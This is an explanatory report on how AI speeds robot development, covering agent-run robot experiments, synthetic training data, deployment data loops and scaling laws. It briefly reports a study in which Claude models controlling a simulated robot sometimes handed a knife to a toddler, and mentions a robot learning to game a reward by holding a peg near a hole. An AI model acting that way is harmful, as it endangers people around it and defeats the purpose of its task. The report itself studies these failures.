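Each group had only one team, so a single mistake could account for much of the difference, and the twofold speed-up is a rough figure. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so being without it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people.

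Ten months later, in the second *Project Fetch* study (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 did the same programming tasks alone, while a researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved commands. Over three attempts, it took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete the four tasks. This was about 19 times faster than the Claude team, a gap too large for bad luck to explain. Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its models' robotics skills, so this too is a spillover from general progress in AI.

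Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and made it push, but couldn't control the push well enough to bring the ball back. People using a hand controller had managed this after some practice, by watching where the ball rolled and correcting. The manufacturer's software also did the hardest part of the control, keeping the four-legged robot walking.

Outside such experiments, laboratories and factories typically spend weeks or months getting their devices to work together, according to Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026). Anthropic says a shared standard for AI agents cuts this to hours or minutes, but it was still testing the standard with its first partners when it made this claim.

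### AI that runs the experiments

Robots can also learn by trial and error. A program called a reward function scores each attempt, and training adjusts the robot's neural network to raise the score. Good reward functions are difficult to write. If one gives points for holding a peg close to a hole, the robot may learn to hold it there and never insert it. In a system called Eureka, a language model writes the reward function, simulated robots train with it, and the language model revises it based on the results. The simulator runs thousands of attempts a minute, so a bad reward function wastes little time.

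In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) moved this kind of research to real robots. They used coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs on their own. First, the agents wrote programs to score each attempt and put the objects back in place. People helped at this stage by recording a few minutes of successes and failures and checking the agents' work. The agents then worked without help, changing the training code, testing the results on the robot, studying the failures and trying again.

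The agents succeeded in 99% of attempts at tasks such as inserting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie, with eight tries allowed per attempt. A robot with a 44% chance of success on each try would also reach 99% over eight independent tries, although these robots could also see what had gone wrong on the previous try.

Tasks were much harder on real hardware than in simulation. In one task, the robot had to push a T-shaped block onto a target. Agents based on three different language models all solved it in simulation, but only one did so on a real robot, where friction and how the block moved varied from one attempt to the next.

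Using eight robots and eight agents instead of one of each cut the time to solve the block task from about five hours to two, and the time for pin insertion from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Both speedups were much less than eightfold. The robots often stood idle while the agents read logs, wrote code or summarised one another's work, and the share of time they spent idle grew with the size of the fleet. Faster language models would therefore speed up this kind of research, at least until the agents keep every robot busy.

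Whether such systems get better at improving themselves is a separate question. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, express the difference in two equations:

xₜ₊₁ = U(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ) and φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ).

Here x is the robot's skill, D is its latest experience, and φ is the procedure that turns experience into skill. U updates the skill, and R updates the procedure. In ordinary robot learning only x changes, so the robot gets better at grasping but no better at learning to grasp. Changing φ makes the process recursive, but the new procedure may be no better than the old one. To show that it is better, researchers have to compare what the two procedures achieve when they start from the same level of skill and have the same budget.

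ENPIRE describes an early form of such a change. After the pin task, the agents wrote down what had worked, and later agents used these notes to reach a high success rate at inserting graphics cards. The shorter times with eight robots don't show that the procedure was better in this sense, because the larger fleet also had a larger budget.

### Practice that never happened

AI can also produce training examples for robots. *R²D²*, an undated NVIDIA article, describes a method that first trains a video-generating model on a small number of real demonstrations. The model then produces videos of the same robot doing new tasks in new places. A second network estimates which movements would have produced each video, and the videos paired with these movements serve as demonstrations. NVIDIA says this let it develop an update of its robot model GR00T N1 in 36 hours, compared with nearly three months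 if people had recorded the data.

That would be about 60 times faster, but the three months are the company's own estimate, and NVIDIA sells the chips and software for this work. Combining real demonstrations with ordinary physics simulation has produced a better-defined result. Even with 400 real demonstrations, adding simulated ones raised success rates by an average of 38%. Matching the camera's viewpoint and varying the scenes mattered more than making the images realistic.

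Generated and simulated data should help most with tasks where images contain the information the robot needs. Generated videos, like real ones, don't record forces, and a robot trained in a simulation with inaccurate friction can learn movements that fail on a real table.

### Getting more from a sensor

Software can clean up a poor measurement by adding what it has learned about the world. In 2018 Chen Chen, Vladlen Koltun and colleagues trained a network on pairs of photographs of the same dark scenes, one with a short exposure and one with an exposure 100 to 300 times longer. The network learned to turn the short exposure into a clear picture by filling the gaps in the recording with what such scenes usually look like.

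A robot may gain much less from this than a photographer does, because the robot's own network can learn to fill the same gaps. Wu and colleagues tested something similar by training one version of their model to reproduce the output of a separate network that specialises in depth. In simulation, this raised the success rate by one to two percentage points. On real robots, the rate rose from 16.2% to 16.9%, with gains on two types of robot and losses on the other two. If the trials were divided evenly among the models, chance could easily produce a difference that small.

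The gain should be larger when the software uses a reading that the robot previously ignored. ENPIRE's agents used the force of the motors that close the gripper as a rough substitute for touch. Xiao and colleagues found these readings crucial for noticing slips and controlling the grip in precise tasks. This required no new sensor, although the readings don't show where on the fingertip an object is slipping.

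AI can also change what a sensor records, by designing its hardware and software together. In 2021, Ethan Tseng, Felix Heide and colleagues designed a camera half a millimetre wide this way, letting a computer adjust the shape of its tiny light-bending posts and the network that reconstructs the picture at the same time. The pictures were about as good as those from an ordinary lens roughly half a million times larger in volume. A camera that small could fit in a robot's fingertip, but this was a laboratory device. Improved processing, such as the radar algorithms on Waymo's robotaxis, reaches customers sooner because a company can add it to sensors it already makes. New materials for touch sensors are likely to take longest, even if AI proposes them, because somebody has to make and test each one.

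### Does the whole project get faster?

None of these experiments timed the development of a robot from start to finish. If programming takes a fifth of a project's time and AI makes programming 19 times faster, the whole project gets only about 19% shorter. Hardware trials, repairs and safety tests take up much of the remaining time, and AI speeds them up less.

Mistakes also do more damage on a real machine than on a computer, where a faulty program can be run again. In *Project Fetch*, the Claude team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran their main comparison in simulation partly because unsafe movements had damaged equipment in their tests on real robots.

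General models may even increase the amount of safety testing robots need. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. When the researchers described the situations in text, the models nearly always behaved well. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings. Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so failure rates in real use would differ, but developers can't rely on text tests alone.

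Testing takes time because it takes many trials to show that serious failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a robot makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, it has to complete about 3,000 without one. At two minutes per task, that takes 100 hours. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes 10,000 hours, or about 14 months for one robot working around the clock and seven weeks for eight. After a major software update, much of this testing may need repeating. Simulation can find many failures beforehand, but only real trials can show whether the simulator was accurate.

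AI can save more than programming time when it removes whole steps from a project, such as collecting demonstrations. Wu and colleagues collected 39,000 demonstrations for their 100 tasks, while Astra needed none for its 42. So far this works mainly for tasks that require understanding more than precision. A company that uses a ready-made robot to sort varied objects might save most of its development time, but one that is developing a new hand to insert connectors still has to build the hand, wear it out, repair it and test it again.

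## Do working robots produce the data that makes robots better?

A robot that folds boxes in a packing plant makes hundreds of attempts a day, and its cameras can record them all. If the recordings improve the robot's model, and the better model leads to more robots being deployed, the result is a deployment data loop, which the industry calls a data flywheel.

### One turn of the loop

Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π models, has described in unusual detail one cycle in which working robots produced data that improved them. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used a method they call RECAP to teach two-armed robots to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso.

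The robots first collect data by attempting the task with their current model. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over remotely (teleoperation) to correct a serious mistake.

The recordings then need sorting, because a successful attempt can contain clumsy movements and a failed one can contain good ones. A second neural network learns to estimate how much longer the task will take from any moment. Suppose it estimates that a half-folded box needs another 20 seconds. If the robot spends 2 seconds on a movement and the new estimate is 15, the movement saved 3 seconds. If the robot instead spends those 2 seconds bending a flap the wrong way and the estimate rises to 40, the movement added 22 seconds. Movements that score above a threshold get a positive label, and the others get a negative one.

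Next, the researchers train the robot's model on all the recordings, with the labels as an extra input. Failed attempts stay useful because the model learns what both kinds of movement look like. At work, the robot runs the model with the label always set to positive, to get movements of that kind.

Before sending the new model to the robots, a careful company tests it on boxes and shirts kept out of the training data, and keeps the old model unless the new one does better. In box assembly, the number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round of training and doubled only after the second, so a company that installed every update automatically would have slowed its customers' packing lines.

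With RECAP, the robots made more than twice as many espressos and folded more than twice as many difficult garments per hour as they did with the same model trained on demonstrations. Their failures fell by about half. The robots made only 300 attempts per round at folding T-shirts and shorts, with no corrections by operators, and after two rounds they folded 50% more of them per hour.

This is good evidence that a robot's own experience improves its model. But Amin and colleagues ran only two rounds, with their own staff, and trained separate specialist models for the tasks. Each round also started again from the original general model, because training further on the previous round's result risked gradual drift. The experiment therefore showed that practice at folding shirts improved shirt folding, but didn't test whether it also helped with making espresso.

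### Knowing whether an attempt worked

The loop works best where success is easy to detect. A suction gripper's pressure sensor registers a dropped parcel, and a camera can check whether a box has the right shape. It is harder to tell whether a kitchen is tidy, because that is a matter of judgement, and it is impossible to see on the day whether a glued joint will hold for ten years.

Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts an hour and a person needs 10 seconds to label the video of each. Every hour of robot work takes about 17 minutes of human work, so a fleet of 1,000 robots needs about 280 people labeling videos at any time. A reliable sensor can produce the same labels with almost no human work, so the fleet can grow without adding more people to label videos.

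RECAP depended on people to label the results, correct mistakes and put objects back in place. Language models may take over some of this work, as they did when Xiao and colleagues' agents wrote their own scoring programs. Human supervision can also produce labels as a by-product. A driver who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car marks the previous few seconds as suspect, though drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to the software.

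### Four robots instead of one

The loop also depends on whether adding robots speeds up learning. The robot maker AgiBot tested this with a system that trains continuously. Its robots send recordings to a data centre while they work and usually receive an improved model within seconds or tens of seconds of an update. *SOP* (2026) reports how long one, two and four robots took to reach 80% success at restocking shop shelves. The robot-minutes column shows that time multiplied by the number of robots.

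| Robots | Minutes to 80% success | Robot-minutes | Success after three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 | 174 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 127 | 253 | 88.7% |
| 4 | 72 | 287 | 92.5% |

The researchers call the scaling near-linear, which somewhat overstates the result. Four robots learned 2.4 times as fast as one, so each contributed only about 60% as much as a robot working alone. If every further fourfold increase had the same effect, 256 robots would learn about 34 times as fast as one. That estimate is unreliable because the single robot barely reached 80% before the three-hour limit, and a slightly different target could have changed the 2.4 ratio. The researchers leave the scaling of much larger fleets as an open question.

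A second result from the same experiments is better evidence of the value of robot data. Training a model on another 80 hours of demonstrations, after it had learned from half of the researchers' set, raised its success rate from 58% to 61%. Three hours of practice on the robots instead raised it from 57% to 80%. That was at most 12 robot-hours, assuming four robots worked the whole time. Practice shows the mistakes that this particular model makes and how to recover from them, whereas demonstrations mostly show a skilled person doing the task correctly.

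However, models that had started with more demonstrations were still better after the same three hours of practice, so practice didn't replace the earlier training. The gain also came partly from human skill, because people stepped in to correct the robots.

Some researchers want to avoid retraining altogether. In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) left the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra unchanged and stored each new skill as a separate procedure, with notes on what had gone wrong. Their system succeeded in 99.9% of trials on a standard set of simulated tasks. A stored skill is easy to inspect, and adding one doesn't change the model the others use. Nie and colleagues hypothesize that robots with more reusable experience will need less teaching for each new task.

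### How much data an improvement takes

Researchers describe the returns to data with a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's performance to the data, parameters or computing power used to train it. For data, the usual form is

error = (A/D)^α + E,

where D is the amount of data and A is a constant. The exponent α determines how fast the error falls, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

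Suppose α is 0.3 and E is zero. Halving the error then takes 2^(1/0.3), or about ten times as much data. If a robot trained on 1,000 hours of recordings fails with 20% of boxes, it needs about 10,000 hours to reach 10%, 100,000 hours to reach 5% and 22 million hours to reach 1%. If E is 2%, no amount of data will bring the failure rate down to 1%.

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, collected measurements from 327 papers on AI models for robots. Across 131 comparisons, the average exponent relating error to the amount of data was 0.28, where a higher exponent means that error falls faster as data increases. The median was 0.22, which means that halving the error takes 24 times as much data. Error fell much more slowly on unfamiliar tasks (0.16) than on familiar ones (0.39). The best result in each comparison averaged only 67% success.

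The exponents are less precise than they look. Only 13% of the papers varied the amount of data, model size or computing power, and the largest dataset in a comparison was typically ten times the smallest, which is too small an increase to halve the error at the average exponent. Many of the comparisons had just three data points, and a curve with three adjustable constants can fit three points almost regardless of the true relationship. Sartor and Thompson also restricted their main analysis to exponents between 0 and 1, which excludes cases where more data made results worse.

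A larger experiment nevertheless gives nearly the same number. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports tests of a model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi on four household jobs, such as putting away shoes, in homes new to the model. Without any earlier training on movements, the model succeeded 26% of the time. With about 2,500 hours of recorded movements it reached 53%, and with 20,000 hours it reached 75%. Failures fell from 47% to 25% as the data grew eightfold, which gives an exponent of 0.30. The last doubling of the data added 6 percentage points.

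### What the curves assume

A scaling law extrapolates safely only if the new data are as varied and accurate as the old, the tests resemble the earlier ones, and the model is large enough to learn from the added data. The exponent also depends on the task. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, it shrank from 0.72 to 0.19 as the hole got tighter around the peg.

Even the floor E can depend on how researchers train the model. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that predict how a scene will change when a robot moves, so that the robot can compare possible movements before making one. The researchers fitted a curve to the errors of networks with up to 2 billion parameters, and it very accurately predicted the errors of networks two and four times larger. According to the same curve, the largest network was already close to its floor, so more computing power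 would improve it little. When the researchers trained the networks on longer predictions and sharper images, the floor dropped.

A robot's abilities can also change abruptly even when the curve is smooth. In the same simulations, no network could plan how to push an object to a target until its training had used about 10²² calculations. Beyond that point, networks of several sizes began to succeed. On a real robot arm, the largest network grasped objects in 67% of trials but completed a pick-and-place task in 27%.

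Driving offers far more data than household robotics. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Waymo's models on 447,000 hours of recordings to predict the paths of other road users and plan the car's own. The models' error fell along a power law as computing power grew, and they also drove better in simulation, where the car's mistakes change what happens next. For the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it needed much more data relative to its size. The researchers suspect this is because uncommon driving situations take a lot of data to learn.

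Other driving models have plateaued with much less data. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), models that learned to imitate recorded drivers improved very little beyond about 20,000 traffic scenes. Waymo's study used 60 million 30-second recordings, so one system's plateau is a poor guide to where another will stop improving.

The Waymo study shows that driving data improve driving models, but it isn't proof of a data loop because it doesn't test what a driverless fleet learns from its own trips. To keep the quality high, Baniodeh and colleagues used only recordings of human safety drivers and left out every mile that a car had driven by itself. Their 5.6 million miles equal about 2% of the distance Waymo's cars had covered without a driver by June 2026.

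### How strong the loop would have to be

These exponents make it possible to calculate when the loop would speed itself up. Assume that every working robot records the same amount of useful data, and that customers put η% more robots to work whenever the error falls by 1%. With an error floor of zero, data then accumulate at the rate

dD/dt = kD^(αη),

where k is a constant. The growth rate of the data rises only if αη is above 1, so this product plays the same role as the feedback strength β. With α at 0.3, η has to be above 3.3.

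Halving the error takes ten times the data, so the number of working robots would have to grow more than tenfold with each halving. If the fleet only doubled each time, αη would be 0.3, and the robots would keep getting better and more numerous, but at a falling percentage rate.

Real demand is less smooth than this. A packing plant may have no use for a robot that fails on one box in ten, but order fifty once it fails on only one in a thousand. The loop could therefore run above the threshold for a while, as robots reach the reliability that many customers need, and drop below it once those customers have enough robots. Falling hardware prices could also enlarge the fleet, whether or not the data improves the robots.

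### New places rather than more hours

A thousand robots in one warehouse record less than a thousand times as much useful data as one robot, because they work around the same shelves, under the same lighting and with mostly the same parcels.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) compares the effects of the variety and the amount of training data. The researchers recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, then tested the trained robots more than 15,000 times in the real world. Performance with new objects and in new rooms improved with the number of objects and rooms used for training, following a power law. More demonstrations in the same room helped at first, but the benefit soon disappeared.

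Four people collected enough data in one afternoon to teach robots to fold towels and unplug chargers in unfamiliar places, with about 90% success on each task. They recorded 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, using a different object in each place. They demonstrated the movements with hand-held grippers, so they didn't have to carry a robot from room to room.

The next table compares the exponents. In the last row, the number of different objects or rooms has to grow. That row uses the range that Sartor and Thompson give for that study.

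| Measurement | Exponent | Growth needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Sartor and Thompson, average | 0.28 | 12 times the data |
| Familiar tasks | 0.39 | 6 times |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.16 | 87 times |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, new homes | 0.30 | 10 times |
| Number of objects and rooms | 0.45 to 0.84 | 2 to 5 times as many |

The first robots to be sold usually repeat one job in one place, so their data lacks variety and does less to improve later robots. A company with robots in a hundred different shops would learn more than a competitor with a hundred robots in one factory. Privacy may also limit the data, since people are least likely to want a camera in the homes with the most varied clutter.

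Andrei Danescu, whose company Dexory makes tall robots that scan warehouse shelves, argues that useful data come from recording the same operation every day by the same rules. That makes sense for a model of how a warehouse changes over time, but it is less convincing for a robot hand that has to handle an unfamiliar cup.

### Is robotics short of data?

The roboticist Ken Goldberg has estimated a "100,000-year data gap" between robots and language models. This is how long a person would need to read all the text used to train large language models (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*). That is nearly 900 million hours of reading day and night. Goldberg also points out that when companies pay people to generate robot data, eight hours of tedious work yield only eight more hours of data.

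Yao Maoqing, a partner at AgiBot, gave a smaller figure in July 2026. According to 董, in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*, Yao thinks the industry may need 100 million hours of data before a robot can follow open-ended instructions straight out of the box and succeed at common tasks 70% to 80% of the time. He also estimates that there is less than one ten-thousandth as much robot data as leading language models train on.

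The American company Generalist takes the opposite view. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, has the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company had 270,000 hours of data on people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week.

Part of the disagreement is about what the numbers measure. Goldberg's figure is the size of the text collection, and robots don't necessarily need that many hours of data. An hour of reading is perhaps 15,000 words, while an hour of video from one camera contains about 100,000 pictures, many nearly identical. Robot models also start with much of what language models learned from text. Yao's estimate addresses the question more directly, but 董's report doesn't derive it from a scaling law, and Yao also runs a company that sells robot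 data.

Generalist has a commercial interest in declaring the data shortage over, since it sells models trained on its own data. It showed that a company can now collect data quickly, but its scaling law implies that more data would still help, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the shortage is over. Xiaomi's researchers, who had over 100,000 hours of recordings, concluded that data were still the main bottleneck, because adding data improved their model more than making the model larger did.

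The rate of data collection matters more for the loop than today's totals. At 10,000 hours a week, reaching Yao's figure of 100 million hours would take about 190 years. AgiBot had built 15,000 robots by the end of June 2026. If all of them worked ten hours a day, 300 days a year, they would record 45 million hours a year and pass that figure in a little over two years. Working robots also pay for themselves, while people who record demonstrations must be paid for every hour. This is the best argument for the deployment data loop, but the calculation assumes that customers share the recordings and that the robots do varied work.

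### A robot model trained on people

Generalist's GEN-0 and its successor, GEN-1, are the most striking evidence of how much physical data can improve robot models. In experiments with GEN-0, a network with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more training, while networks with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The company then took versions trained on different amounts of data and adapted each to 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food. More data reduced the error on all 16, again following a power law.

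That law describes how closely the model predicts recorded movements, which is easier to measure than whether a robot finishes the job. The team behind the towel-folding robots found that prediction accuracy often doesn't match success at the task. Generalist therefore also compared models on real robots, with testers who didn't know which model they were watching, and more data raised the success rate there too. The company found that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

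GEN-1 followed in April 2026, with more than 500,000 hours of data. Generalist compared it on three tasks with GEN-0 and with a network that had no earlier training:

| Task | No earlier training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Each GEN-1 result took only about an hour of data from the robot itself. GEN-1 folded a box in 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models, and folded 200 boxes in a row without help. Generalist chose the tasks. It acknowledges that others it tried did not reach 99%, and that some jobs need more than 99%.

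The jump in success rate from 64% to 99% is too large for the extra data to explain. With an exponent of 0.3, going from 270,000 to 500,000 hours would cut failures from 36% to about 30%, but they fell to 1%. A steeper exponent on these tasks could explain some of that difference, but not most of it. Generalist also used more computing power, better training methods, guidance from people and learning from the robot's own attempts, and it hasn't published how much each contributed.

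The half million hours came from people who wore inexpensive sensors while they worked. Generalist says it trained the base models of GEN-0 and GEN-1 without robot data. Xiaomi collected its 100,000 hours with hand-held grippers, then added about 10,000 hours of mostly robot data. Working robots therefore contributed little to two of the largest collections of physical data.

If people can supply the broad experience a model needs, a newcomer can buy sensors, hire people and catch up without selling any robots. That seriously weakens the case that the company with the most robots will have the best model. There may still be a feedback loop in which better robots bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more recordings of people. But investors can fund those recordings long before any robot works, and they can also withdraw the funding.

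Robots seem to matter more at the end of training. GEN-1 needed an hour on the robot for each task, and its success rate depends partly on learning from its own attempts. In AgiBot's comparison, three hours of practice helped more than 80 hours of demonstrations. A human hand has different joints and a different sense of touch from a gripper, so recordings of people can't show which mistakes a particular robot will make.

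Several developers now divide the work along these lines. According to 董, Dyna Robotics starts with internet material and first-person video of people, adds recordings of robots doing many tasks, and values recordings from customers' sites most. The company looks for moments when a robot makes a mistake, recovers and still finishes the job. In this arrangement, most of the hours of data come from people, but the product becomes reliable through the few hours that working robots add.

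### Do larger fleets improve faster?

The restocking experiment is the most direct evidence that working robots produce data that makes robots better, but it used at most four robots, in a company's own test area. AgiBot has since reported using reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, across about a hundred robots. Learning curves for one, ten and a hundred robots on the same tasks would show whether the gain per robot keeps shrinking.

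Another difficulty for fleets on real jobs is that good robots make few mistakes to learn from. AgiBot's robots worked for six days on an electronics production line in Nanchang and completed nearly 65,000 operations with 99.99% success, which means about six or seven failures. If failures are the most useful recordings, a company that cuts its error rate tenfold needs ten times as many robots to keep collecting failures at the same pace. It can reduce the problem by moving robots to harder jobs, where they fail more often, but customers pay for reliable robots.

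Self-driving cars are the largest test so far, and they give little support to the idea that fleet size decides which company leads. Tesla's driver-assistance software has run in far more cars than Waymo has ever had, yet Waymo is far ahead in driverless miles. The companies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the value of data, and Tesla may have improved faster than it would have with fewer cars. But the data from its cars wasn't enough to make up for Waymo's other advantages.

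A robot maker could measure that value from its archives. It could train one model on all its customers' recordings and another on recordings from a random tenth of its robots, then compare the models at sites that supplied no data. With an exponent of 0.3, the model trained on all the recordings should fail half as often. If most of the recordings repeat the same easy cases, the two models will perform almost equally well, and the maker will know to send its next thousand robots somewhere new.

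## Does data from the physical world make AI more capable in general?

Recordings of physical work clearly help robots. If they also helped AI models reason, write and do research, every working robot could add a little to AI progress as a whole.

### The case for learning from the world

Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on having a body that perceives and acts. It assumes that words get their meaning from experience. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system that knows only symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The view also assumes that other people's descriptions can't replace the experience. If both assumptions are true, a model trained only on text should fail at any task that requires real understanding.

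A 1963 experiment with kittens supports part of this. Richard Held and Alan Hein kept pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten walked around, and its movements pulled the other along in a small gondola, so both saw much the same things. The walkers learned to stretch out their paws as a surface approached and to avoid an apparent drop. The passengers didn't, although they caught up after two days of moving freely in the light. Seeing without acting was evidently not enough for learning to guide movement by sight, but Held and Hein didn't test anything like reasoning. The second premise is also doubtful for language models, because they learn from text written by people with bodies, and that text can teach them, for example, that wet glasses slip.

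The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues from quantities. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun assumes that the two optic nerves have 2 million fibres between them and that each carries about one byte a second. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of roughly three bytes each:

child: 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 1 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

language model: 30 × 10¹² × 3 ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

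So a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes as the model has from text, even though that text is more than anyone could read in a lifetime. In an earlier estimate, LeCun assumed ten bytes per fibre and a smaller collection of text, which gave the child about 50 times as much data as the model.

The comparison favours physical data only if a byte from the eye provides about as much useful information as a byte of text. That is unlikely, since most of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason without any of the visual data in the calculation. They still have touch and hearing, so their example is evidence that vision is unnecessary, but doesn't show whether a body is.

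David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of learning by trial and error, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI is running out of good human data, and that imitating people can't take it beyond what people know. In their example, an AI trained on the ideas of a thousand years ago would reason about physics as people did then, and only testing its ideas against the real world could correct it. They therefore expect the next advances to come from agents that act, observe the results and learn from them.

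One of the essay's main examples, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, has no body, although the essay is often read as an argument for robots. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by practising with a program that checks proofs. It needed reliable correction, which software can provide in mathematics. The essay's argument therefore supports using physical data only for questions that can't be answered without it.

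### What happens to language when a model also learns from images

Google's PaLM-E (2023) was an early test of whether physical data helps a general model. Danny Driess and colleagues connected a language model to an image network and trained the combination on web data and robot recordings. Training on this mixture made the model much better at robot tasks than training on robot data alone. But its scores on tests of writing text fell, by 87% for the smallest version and 4% for the largest. The language model had finished its original training before it received any images, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a model learns from text and images from the start.

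LeCun took part in a large study that did train its models from scratch. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, call text "a lossy compression of reality" and point out that good text is running out. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same amount of text plus an equal amount of video, captioned images or a mixture that included robot navigation. Adding video alone made the model slightly better at predicting ordinary web text, while adding the full mixture made it slightly worse. All the additions made it somewhat worse at predicting a less familiar kind of text.

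In further runs, the team compared models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With the largest computing budget and a standard network, the model that also learned from images scored 13.3 and the text-only model 13.6. With a network that sends each token through a few specialised parts, the model that also learned from images did slightly worse, scoring 12.3 against 12.0. Because the direction of the difference depended on the network's design, the effect of images on text prediction is probably close to zero. Text, however, consistently helped the models generate images.

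Tong and colleagues also tested how much the robot recordings helped a model predict what a moving robot's camera would see next. Adding general video to 50 billion tokens of navigation data helped more than doubling the navigation data. When they kept the total at 200 billion tokens, the model did about as well with 1% navigation data as with larger shares, so it learned even this physical skill mostly from general video.

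Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, measured the effect on language more precisely in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. They trained every model on 250 billion tokens of text, and trained some on as many as 75 billion additional tokens of images with accompanying text. With the additional data, the largest model's average score on 16 text tests rose from 44.8 to 46.0. Part of that gain may come from the text accompanying the images, or from chance. The score on one spatial test, for instance, rose from 36 to 41, but the text-only model had scored 40 at its previous checkpoint.

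A model that learned from both text and images needed between 5% and 17% more computing power in total to predict text as well as a text-only model. A developer who has a fixed amount of computing power and cares only about predicting text should therefore leave the images out.

The group's next experiment, *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), removed the problem of the extra text. Two sets of models received the same text in the same order, with the same settings and the same number of tokens. The only difference was that one set saw the images and the other saw blank padding in their place. The error in predicting pure text differed by about a tenth of a per cent at most, and average scores on general language tests were nearly the same. But on spatial problems described entirely in words, the largest model did better if it had seen images:

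| Test, in words only | Trained with images | Trained with blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning, average | 44.3% | 39.9% |
| Planning how to stack blocks | 27.6% | 21.0% |
| Building towers from 5 to 12 blocks | 16.6% | 13.0% |

This is the best evidence so far that visual data can improve a model's reasoning on tasks that don't include a picture. Over the course of training, the benefit was consistent for locating objects, following routes and planning, but close to zero on average for geometry and everyday physics. It also varied between models, at only about 1.2 points for the two next-largest, and Wu and colleagues trained each pair of models only once. The model trained on images made the mistake of trying to pick up a block with another block on top of it more often than the other model did.

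A defender of physical data could reply that these models are too small. The largest model in the Tencent experiments used 3 billion parameters at a time. Tong and colleagues found that the best ratio of visual to text data rises as models grow, and estimated that it is 51 times as high for a standard network with a trillion parameters as for one with a billion. Images might therefore contribute more to a very large model that has enough of them. The experiments also left out force and touch, so they can't rule out a benefit from data that only robots or instrumented gloves record.

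Visual data doesn't have to come from the physical world either. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026), models learned more from pictures of document pages than from text extracted from the same pages. The pictures preserve figures, equations and layout, and can be made with a scanner, without a robot. Reasoning about images can also improve without new images. *Magistral* (2025) reports that the French company Mistral took models that could already interpret images and trained them on text-only reasoning problems. Their scores on several image-based tests improved, in one case by 12 points to 52%.

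### What AI achieved in 2026 without robots

AI has produced some of its most impressive results in mathematics. Progress in such abstract work should have stalled by now if general ability depended on physical experience. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared in November 2026, as did a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, which an AI system found on the third day of a run. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

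Mathematics is unusually well suited to learning without a body. A computer can fully check a formal proof, so a model can practise as much as its computing budget allows. Research on AI is a harder test of such learning because experiments can fail for unclear reasons and someone has to judge which ones are worth running.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much of such work the company's agents have taken over. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, sees the same trend in publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)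 add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

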